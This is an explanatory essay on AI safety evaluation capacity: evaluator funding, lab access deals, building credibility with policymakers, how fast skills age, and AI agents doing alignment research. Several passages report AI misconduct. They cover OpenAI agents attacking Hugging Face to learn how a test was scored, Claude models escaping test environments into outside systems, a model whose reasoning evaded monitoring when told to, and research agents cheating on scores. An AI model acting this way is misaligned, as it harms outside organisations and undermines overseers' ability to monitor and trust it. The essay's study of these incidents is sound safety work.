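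Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre could use more money because the specialists it needs can easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wants it to recruit people for tours of duty, as the British do. He had also told lawmakers that the centre should focus on standards, because NIST is good at them. The centre's remit affects whom it should hire, since writing standards takes different skills from breaking into a simulated network.

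Congress considered several ways to strengthen CAISI during the year:

- A Senate bill from February would give the centre a basis in law and widen the government's authority to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.
- FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft House bill that would authorise $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029.
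- A narrower House bill would provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it in June, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the narrower bill, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know how much it would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment. If one of these bills becomes law, it will only authorise the spending, and Congress will still have to provide the money separately. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

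Obernolte argues that it is unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency, and the recent history of federal AI hiring supports him. In October 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to recruit AI specialists quickly, and by July 2024 the White House reported more than 200 hires. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Within weeks, his administration began dismissing large numbers of probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two and have weaker job protection. Many of the government's AI specialists were on probation because they had been hired so recently.

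There seems to be no official count of how many of those specialists left. Many of them worked on using AI in public services rather than studying its risks, so the direct loss to AI safety was probably smaller than the total number of departures. But the next administration that wants to hire such people will have to persuade them that the job will last. A law that protects CAISI would help, even before it brings in any extra money.

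### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had carried out during a cybersecurity test.

METR published its findings on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. It concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked. Establishing this required OpenAI's own records, so the company must have let the investigators see a good deal. The investigators also needed experience with AI agents to interpret what they saw. Before the attack, METR already had the staff and a working relationship with OpenAI, and few other organisations had both.

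Five weeks is quick for an investigation of this size, but too long for a company that has to decide within days whether to keep using a model. By October METR was also investigating how Anthropic's Claude models had got out of test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide. If a third serious incident had happened at the same time, METR would have had to delay some of its work or leave it to another evaluator.

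The British government's 2026 Budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports. The unit will compete with the AI Security Institute and METR for people who can read agents' transcripts and work out what went wrong.

### Evaluators inside the labs

After these incidents, outside evaluators began to get much better access. Six METR employees now have company hardware and office space at Anthropic, and can use roughly the same internal systems as its risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models as still off limits. Working on a lab's hardware spares an evaluator much of the expense of building secure computing, but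 it leaves the lab in control of the equipment.

Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. It can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. These terms give METR more freedom to publish its conclusions than its evidence. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment, for instance, meant that readers had to take much of it on trust.

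Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR has the highest level, which is similar to an employee's access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. An evaluator can therefore build trust through a small project, but the company decides whether to offer a larger one.

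OpenAI signed its agreements on November 16. Apollo Research will first assess whether training rewarded models for secretly working against the company. It will then check whether strong tests provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR's first project at OpenAI is to look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, such as looking for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

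Mowshowitz describes a condition in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI that restricts what Apollo can publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also means an evaluator has to be good at finding evidence as well as interviewing people.

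Staff also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with independent assessors. Whoever is right, an engineer who has read about the dismissals may be less willing to mention a problem. METR had proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if employees believed the interviews were private.

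### More work than evaluators

Embedded teams require many people. If six companies each wanted six evaluators all year, they would need 36, more than METR's whole staff in McAleese's 2025 count. METR also has to keep people free to respond to incidents and to do the research that makes its tests useful.

Governments are creating more demand for AI safety expertise. Illinois's required audits and California's registry of auditors give private evaluators more work, although the draft Great American AI Act would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models and could remove some of it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The department would need staff who can understand these reports, but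 its main AI centre has a budget of $10 million a year.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to prepare for automated AI research before knowing how dangerous it will be. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists seven areas for action, including "state capacity", the government's ability to understand and respond to automation. They point out that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside companies, and recommend laws requiring companies to be more open about how they manage its risks. Each proposal has to be worth doing even if the danger turns out to be small. Training government evaluators probably meets that condition, since the same people could test models for hacking ability or check software that agencies want to buy.

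More money would help only some evaluators. Computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model, and it's currently unclear who should pay them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, far more than METR has recently raised. Payment from a lab lets a company hire evaluators faster but somewhat reduces trust. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. Nonprofits with their own funding avoid much of this problem, but they can grow only as fast as donations allow.

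### The case against a large public institute

A larger government institute could take on some of this work without payment from a lab. The £240 million planned for the UK institute is only about 0.4% of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget for the same four years. Staffing is a greater concern, because the institute's 100 or so specialists are a large group in a small field, and some of them would otherwise be doing safety research at a lab, a university or METR. Expansion makes most sense when the institute can train newcomers or attract people who would never have joined a nonprofit.

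An institute could also become too close to the companies it tests. Some of its staff come from such companies, and some may hope to return. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in AI credits to a new government biosecurity laboratory, twice the £100 million the Treasury is putting in. That laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but a minister might still hesitate to let the institute embarrass two companies whose help the government wants.

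There is no clear evidence that this has happened. The institute has found and reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But it keeps a lot of its research private, partly because detailed results could help attackers, so outsiders can't tell whether it left something out because the information was dangerous or because a company objected.

Companies have more direct influence through their control of access to their models. A lab that dislikes a report could hand over its next model later, or with less information, and an institute without legal powers could do little about it. The institute could still test models that developers publish for download. The AI Security Institute found that the hacking abilities of two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind those of the leading closed models. Testing open models would keep an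 institute's staff in practice if a lab shut them out, but it would not let them warn anyone in time about the lab's newest model.

Fist and colleagues also worry about the opposite danger, that a government might misuse a new regulator or let it concentrate power in a few companies. But an institute could run the tests while a separate regulator uses the results, and a nonprofit such as METR could repeat some tests to check them. All three would need access, which a law could guarantee. The institute and the nonprofit would also need enough qualified people to work on the same model, which the present shortage makes difficult.

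## Building credibility with policymakers

A government can pay for good tests of AI models and still make policy without looking at the results. Ministers and lawmakers hear from far more people than they have time for, and few can check a technical claim themselves, so they tend to ask people they already trust.

Suppose a clerk on a parliamentary committee emails a researcher to ask whether a company can withdraw a model after publishing it for download. She replies within the hour, in four sentences, that it can't, because other people already have copies. A month later he shows her a draft report in confidence. She corrects two mistakes and tells nobody about it. In spring she predicts that a safeguard will fail by autumn, and it does. When the clerk moves to a minister's office, he recommends her to his new colleagues. Then AI agents break into a company one weekend, and the office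 phones her that Sunday.

Money can speed up some of this. A salary that doesn't depend on publishing papers leaves her free to answer at short notice, and a funder can pay for a colleague who writes clear summaries. But money couldn't have shortened the months before her prediction came true. The clerk also needed to see her keep a small secret before he would trust her with a bigger one, and recommending someone unreliable would have made him look foolish.

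### What research on evidence use has found

Most research on how governments use evidence concerns health. A 2014 systematic review by Oliver, Innvar and colleagues covered 145 studies from more than 59 countries. Over two thirds of the studies reported that contact, collaboration or good relationships helped research reach policy. The most common obstacles were poor access to research, in 63 studies, and unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings, in 54. Timing or opportunity was an obstacle in 42 studies and a help in 24. Staff turnover was an obstacle in nine. A few studies found that policymakers valued clearly non-partisan researchers more.

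These numbers show how often a factor came up, which may differ from how much it matters. Most of the studies relied on interviews and surveys, and only 11 observed policymakers at work. Researchers often outnumbered policymakers among the people interviewed, and they may blame bad timing to explain why their own reports went unread. Oliver and colleagues found that studies from very different countries and policy areas had similar findings, and suspected this was partly because they used similar methods.

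Other reviews offer less independent support than they seem to. *New directions in evidence-based policy research* cites a 2002 review of 24 studies, which found that personal contact helped most, alongside a 2011 review of 18 studies on public health. But Oliver and colleagues designed their review as an update of the first and included the second among their 145 studies. A later review, *Barriers and facilitators to uptake of systematic reviews by policy makers*, looked more narrowly at why health officials and managers don't use summaries of research. It lists dense layout, inaccessible language, too much information and a shortage of research on subjects they care about, such as emerging technologies.

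That shortage is probably worse in AI policy. An official who wants to know whether a vaccine works can often find several finished trials, but for a model released last week there may be only one test report, and the company holds most of the other evidence. She therefore has to rely more on an expert's judgement, so trust matters at least as much as it does in health, and she is less likely to notice if she trusts the wrong person. The findings on relationships and timing seem likely to apply to AI policy too. The ranking of obstacles may not, because there seems to be no comparable review of AI policy.

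### Placing experts in government offices

A fellowship can make it much easier for an expert to get to know officials, because she works beside them every day while someone else pays her. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Placements last up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In its review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), Horizon says its programmes helped more than 150 people move into technology policy over three years. Its 2025 fellowship group, the largest up to then, had 27 members.

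TechCongress, which places technologists with members and committees of Congress, has a longer record. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, and 35 of them had become full-time congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One of them, Connor Sandagata, became a policy adviser to the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, covering subjects including AI and export controls. Another 15 fellows started in January 2026.

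Offices hired 27% of TechCongress fellows to stay on, which is fairly good evidence that they found the fellows useful, but not that the fellows improved any law. Both programmes also cover much more than AI safety. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists data privacy and energy policy among the subjects on which the 2026 fellows will advise, so the number of people these programmes have placed to work on catastrophic risks from AI must be well below the totals.

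### Briefing lawmakers from outside

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), began briefing British lawmakers in September 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 introductory meetings up to February 2026, nearly all with lawmakers in person rather than only their staff. She asked each lawmaker to support a public statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation.

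The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. Staffers and MPs had told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Once the number had grown steadily to 40 or 50, supporters started introducing her to colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. By February, more than 100 lawmakers had signed.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains that early on she relied largely on other people's credibility, because she lacked the authority to claim on her own that AI could cause extinction. She showed lawmakers a 2023 statement to that effect and let them read the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it. If someone suspected the company heads of hyping their products, she pointed to scientists with nothing to sell and to employees who had given up shares to speak out.

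She also offered lawmakers help they needed. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly help constituents, and 80% to 85% of the lawmakers she met knew only a little about AI. They liked being able to ask "silly questions". Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records that Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a House of Lords debate on superintelligence that day by thanking ControlAI for help with his speech. He based his question to the government on a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, who could speak with far more authority than a campaign group.

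lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it among the fastest in recent British history. ControlAI had 125 supporters by May 2026, with only about three staff briefing politicians in the UK. The assessment isn't independent, because its authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they disclose, and ControlAI could comment on the draft.

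The comparison also overstates ControlAI's pace a little. Zero Hour, which lgonza considers the most similar campaign, gained the support of 246 MPs and peers for a climate bill in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, or 94 a year, but 32 of them sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which Zero Hour's total leaves out. Counting only Westminster members, ControlAI gained about 70 a year, or 56 if the count starts with its first briefings rather than in December 2024. That is still quick for a new and strange-sounding cause. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI had by May, though the Pledge had well-connected leaders and a popular demand.

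The campaign's figures also suggest that meeting politicians works better than sending them large numbers of emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which won an estimated five to ten supporters. About half of the lawmakers who were not yet supporters when they met its staff went on to sign, although people who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who refuse.

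ControlAI's case shows that a group can collect signatures from many backbenchers and still have little contact with the people who write government policy. Government records from October 2024 to December 2025 show at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The two numbers are hard to compare, because ControlAI concentrated on lawmakers outside the government and ministers have many ordinary reasons to meet companies.

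### The cost of false alarms

An expert can lose credibility by warning of something that doesn't happen, even if the warning was reasonable. Suppose a minister thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be careful or an alarmist. Both kinds of adviser warn of serious incidents within the year, and an incident follows half of the careful adviser's warnings but only a tenth of the alarmist's. After one warning with no incident, the minister should put the chance that the adviser is careful at about 36%, and after three such warnings at about 15%. If a fourth warning comes true, the chance rises to about 46%, still slightly below the original 50%.

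Many warnings are worth acting on even though they will probably come to nothing. If an incident would cost £1 billion and £20 million would prevent it, a minister should pay whenever the risk is above 2%. She should therefore act on a warning of a 5% risk, even though 19 out of 20 such warnings would come to nothing if she ignored them. An adviser can also look wrong when her warning works, because the company fixes the dangerous flaw and the incident never happens. She can protect her credibility by stating the probability in advance and keeping a record of what the company found and fixed.

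Warnings of extinction are harder to judge. Human survival to 2036 would hardly count against Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk, because even he may have thought survival more likely, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to credit him. To judge such an expert, officials need smaller predictions that they can check sooner, such as which safeguards will fail or how a new model will do on a test.

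Politicians have less to lose than advisers from being called alarmist. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, he said he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Voters can weigh everything else he has done, but an adviser depends on officials continuing to ask her, and they may stop.

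García Martínez advises people who brief lawmakers to say how certain they are and to admit when a question is outside their expertise. She thinks lawmakers distrust confidence because everyone who wants something from them sounds confident.

### Funders, parties and changes of government

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The article raised the concern that the network was drawing policymakers' attention to AI catastrophe and away from other problems, possibly to the benefit of those companies. Lazzaro (2023) summarised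 the article for Fortune and described the network's influence as covert.

Supporters replied that the fellows fill a gap in technical expertise, according to Sumability's *Silicon Valley Billionaires Fund AI Fellows in Government to Influence Policy*. That is a good reason to have fellows, but a weaker reason to let a single funder pay for so many of them. A fellow can help an office that has no technical staff, but the funder still influences which kinds of expert are available. On the other hand, a dozen or so salaries are weak evidence that anyone "took over" Washington, and a fellow doesn't necessarily share her funder's views.

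Horizon's link to Open Philanthropy has continued to draw press attention. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later revisited the $2.9 million in seed money that Horizon received from Open Philanthropy. An expert can reduce the damage to her credibility by disclosing who pays her before a reporter does, and by finding more than one funder. Disclosure also helps officials defend their decision to consult her.

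Connections to a political party raise similar suspicions. In 2026 *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, attacked Moskovitz and other donors for making almost all their political donations to Democrats. The group has its own reasons to make this charge, and a donor's political gifts show little about the researchers he funds. But a Republican staffer who has read the paper may hesitate to call one of those researchers.

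President Trump criticizes the policy rather than the funding. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence instead of restricting it. A safety group could have excellent relationships with his staff and still fail to change his position. But his administration's public statements aren't always consistent. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti quotes Vice President Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

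Even without a scandal, experts lose contacts to staff turnover. If a third of an expert's contacts leave their jobs each year, fewer than a third will still be there after three years. Some will keep her number when they move to a better job, as the clerk did, but most of their successors will never have heard of her. When a fellow leaves after two years, her office may also lose the only person who knew which outside experts to trust.

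An election can replace many contacts at once. The Conservative Environment Network, a group of British Conservatives interested in green policy, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. It kept its standing within the party, with about 40% of the 121 remaining Conservative MPs compared with about 37% at its peak, but the party was no longer in government. lgonza takes the network's fall in numbers as a sign that organising within one party is fragile. ControlAI's mix of parties and TechCongress's practice of placing fellows across Congress both offer some protection against this.

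A new government can also bring new opportunities. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, reported that Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet meetings. But Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out that the comprehensive AI bill promised under his predecessor, Keir Starmer, still hadn't appeared by September. Anyone who had spent two years becoming the trusted expert on that bill had gained little from the work.

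### Newcomers after a shock

Some people gain policymakers' attention far faster than the clerk's researcher did. *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, lists Ian Hogarth as a witness at the first session of the committee's inquiry into large language models in September 2023. He had been running the government's AI taskforce for only a few months. ChatGPT had surprised ministers, who wanted to appoint someone quickly, and the appointment gave him authority that would otherwise have taken years to earn.

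Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a better test, because he held no public office. Miotti, who runs ControlAI and wants a ban, writes that Coxon's warning alerted lawmakers around the world to the threat, though his position gives him an incentive to see it as a turning point. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face that summer, and a warning from an unknown engineer would probably have attracted less interest a year earlier.

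On September 8, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that ControlAI had drafted the bill, and that Sobel had worked with the group in March on an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres in an emergency. When the shock gave them an audience, they were already able to put forward a proposal.

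The government refused to support the ban, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government backing. So a newcomer can get attention within days of a shock, but ministers may still not follow her advice. Coxon could describe what he had seen at two labs, but a minister who wanted to know a month later whether a particular safeguard worked would have needed someone with access to the model and a record of reliable tests.

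When Burnham warned a committee of MPs on November 30 that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, he relied on the AI Security Institute, which had been testing models for about three years. He said the institute believes this could happen "though is not certain", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If AI turns out to be easier to control than the institute fears, that qualification will make its next warning easier to believe.

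## Whether skills learned on today's systems stay useful

Someone who spends 2026 testing frontier models learns techniques that work on one kind of model, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. She also practises general research methods, including running fair comparisons and telling real effects from chance. She learns how companies develop AI, including the order of the training stages and where mistakes happen. She gets to know people at the labs and in government, and learns how their institutions make decisions.

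Techniques for working on today's systems probably lose value fastest, because a single change in how companies build models can make these techniques useless. Contacts lose value as people change jobs, though someone who understands how a ministry works can build new ones among the next minister's staff. Knowledge of AI development needs regular updating, while skill in research methods loses very little value over time. Most of the evidence for this order concerns technical skills, and the order may change if AI learns to do research itself.

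### What lasted from 2016

AI safety research has already been through one great change of subject, the move to large language models. Six years before ChatGPT, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
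- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it has to tell rubbish from lost property, but nobody has time to answer a question about every object.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new ways to mop without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

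Researchers were still working on these problems in 2026, usually with language models instead of robots. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, describes tests of whether the model destroys data or makes unauthorised transactions while using a computer. These tests are a modern version of the broken vase. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored, which looks a lot like reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 definitions with real cases, so those definitions were still usable eight years later, although it argues that existing frameworks neglected some aspects of the cases.

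The methods that Amodei and colleagues suggested for preventing side effects have lasted less well. One was to penalise the robot according to how much the room differed from its starting state. They noted that such a robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but suddenly standing still can do harm when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

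"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses penalising empowerment, which measures how precisely an agent can control what happens next. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. The penalty would therefore be tiny even though pressing the button could do enormous damage.

Methods like these need a description of the world as a set of states that a program can compare, which is easy to provide in a simulation. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a test from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments, in which an agent has to get from one place to another without doing anything irreversible. It is much harder to measure how much an AI agent has changed a company's computer systems after a day of writing code on them.

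*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives a rough idea of what researchers use instead. In the study, AI agents were asked to read the literature and correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. One of these, power seeking, is close to the old worry about empowerment. Of the agents' methods for correcting it, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The agents mostly followed the dominant literature, so their choices suggest what recent papers recommend for language models. Only one of the ten behaviours, reward hacking, has the same name as a problem on the 2016 list. Others, such as obeying instructions hidden in a web page, hardly made sense before AI systems could follow written instructions.

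Early theoretical work fared similarly. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown, and researchers now test language models for this behaviour. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a theory from 2016, describes a machine that helps a person while inferring what she wants from her behaviour. Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems of this kind were a long way off. Companies still need to teach AI what people want, but they have mostly done so by collecting people's judgements of a model's answers. Meta, for example, used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbot.

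"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has held up better in its general view of where AI was going than in its proposed methods. It predicted that safety problems would grow as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, put AI into more complex environments and gave it more autonomy, all of which describes the AI agents of 2026. The later careers of two of its authors also suggest that broad knowledge lasts. Dario Amodei and John Schulman both took senior posts at AI companies, where their understanding of how to train AI systems, and their contacts, were presumably more useful to them than their knowledge of impact penalties. But they are among the most successful people in AI, and nobody seems to have traced what happened to the less famous researchers who specialised in gridworlds.

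### Reading a model's reasoning

Safety researchers now rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, a newer technique that may also be short-lived. Reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another AI model can check it for signs of bad behaviour. Reasoning had become integral to language models within about a year, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025). In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the technique valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

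In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The finding comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than the earlier model to break safety and security restrictions. The company still monitors written reasoning, but says the results show a need for auditing methods that go beyond it.

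A change in how companies build models could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm that OpenAI used looped Transformers, a variation on the usual language model design. They feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

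If the experts are right, a specialist in reading chains of thought could find that skill much less useful within a few years of learning it, because of decisions at companies where she has no say. Some of what she knows would still be useful, such as how to test a monitor by planting examples of bad behaviour, then counting how many it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. She could test a monitor that watches a model's actions in the same way. So a five-week course on reading chains of thought may well be worth taking in 2027, but a doctorate solely on that subject would be risky.

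### How technical skills age in other jobs

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) measured how quickly employers' demands change, using about 22.7 million job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. A skill counted as new if it appeared in at least 1,000 advertisements in 2019 and had either not existed in 2007 or become 20 times more common since. To avoid confusing changes in skills with changes in who was hiring, the study compared advertisements by the same employer for the same occupation in the same city.

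About 29% of the 2019 job advertisements listed at least one new skill. The figure was 47% for computer and mathematical jobs and under 20% in fields such as education and law. Old skills also disappeared faster in computing, where about 16% of the 2007 advertisements listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. In technology-intensive jobs, about 41% of advertisements listed a new skill, whether the employer wanted a beginner or someone with at least 12 years' experience. If AI safety is similar, even experienced mentors have to keep learning new skills while they teach.

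Deming and Noray then scored each occupation by how much its required skills had changed:

SkillChange = Σ |share of advertisements in 2019 − share in 2007|

The sum covers every skill employers listed. If the share of job advertisements asking for Python rises from 20% to 80%, that adds 0.6 to the score. The economists scored each college subject by averaging the scores of the jobs its recent graduates held. They used survey data from 2009 to 2017 to compare graduates' earnings at different ages.

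Graduates in a fast-changing subject earned 30% more at age 24 than those in a slower-changing one, but only 20% more at 50. The two subjects are one standard deviation apart in how fast they change, roughly the gap between computer science and history. These figures include education graduates, many of whom become teachers on fixed pay scales, which hides any effect of outdated skills. Among other graduates, the advantage fell from 52% to 16% over the same ages. Deming and Noray, in a summary for Microeconomic Insights, put this advantage at about 25% by age 34, so around half of it had gone within ten years.

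Their explanation is that learning has to outpace obsolescence. In their model, a worker's earnings in year t are proportional to:

(H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Suppose someone leaves school with 10 units of skill and learns one more each year. If 2% of her job's tasks are new each year, she has about 16 useful units after ten years. If 10% are new each year, she has about 7, which is less than she started with.

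The model also predicts that people who learn quickly tend to leave fast-changing jobs, because what they learn is worth more in jobs where it can accumulate. This fits the survey data, in which high-ability graduates were about 5 percentage points more likely than average graduates to work in science and technology in their early twenties, but no more likely by 40. AI safety could lose good researchers to management or policy in the same way, though some of them would be more useful there.

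These figures don't measure how quickly AI safety skills lose value. The technical graduates' advantage shrank because other workers partly caught up, and computer science and engineering graduates still earned about 39% more at age 50 than a comparison group of other graduates. Pay measures what employers want, which may have little to do with reducing the risks from AI. The two sets of advertisements were also 12 years apart, and many of the techniques used on language models are much newer than that.

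Adobe Flash, once a common tool for making animated web pages, is a better example of what happens when a technique becomes obsolete. Deming and Noray cite a 2019 study by Horton and colleagues, which found that demand for Flash skills collapsed after Apple announced it would no longer support Flash. Flash programmers quickly learned other technical skills, so their wages didn't suffer. A safety researcher whose favourite technique stops working might recover just as well, but could face a problem the Flash programmers didn't, which is that AI systems may be able to do the new work too.

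### AI agents as safety researchers

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, AI did a good part of a safety researcher's job. For each of the ten behaviours, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another AI model checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained a small language model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and shared the result with the others before trying again.

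The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed. They took a geometric mean over several tests, so a method that did very well on one test but brought no improvement on another scored zero. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The best methods improved all ten behaviours on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

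For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computer time for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

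Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest between people and AI. The researchers who proposed ideas couldn't test and improve them, which was a large handicap. On three of the seven behaviours, every human idea either failed to score above zero or damaged the model's general abilities, and a single trial run might have revealed the problem. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead was probably luck. Researchers at frontier labs might have produced stronger ideas.

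In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an audit of the ten behaviours to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only problems that people had already identified.

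The agents also depended on earlier human work. People had chosen the behaviours and selected the tests. Without the survey of past research, the agents' score on one behaviour fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though that comparison used only one run with the survey and one without. About 2.4% of the agents' methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI researcher more intent on high scores could manipulate the tests themselves.

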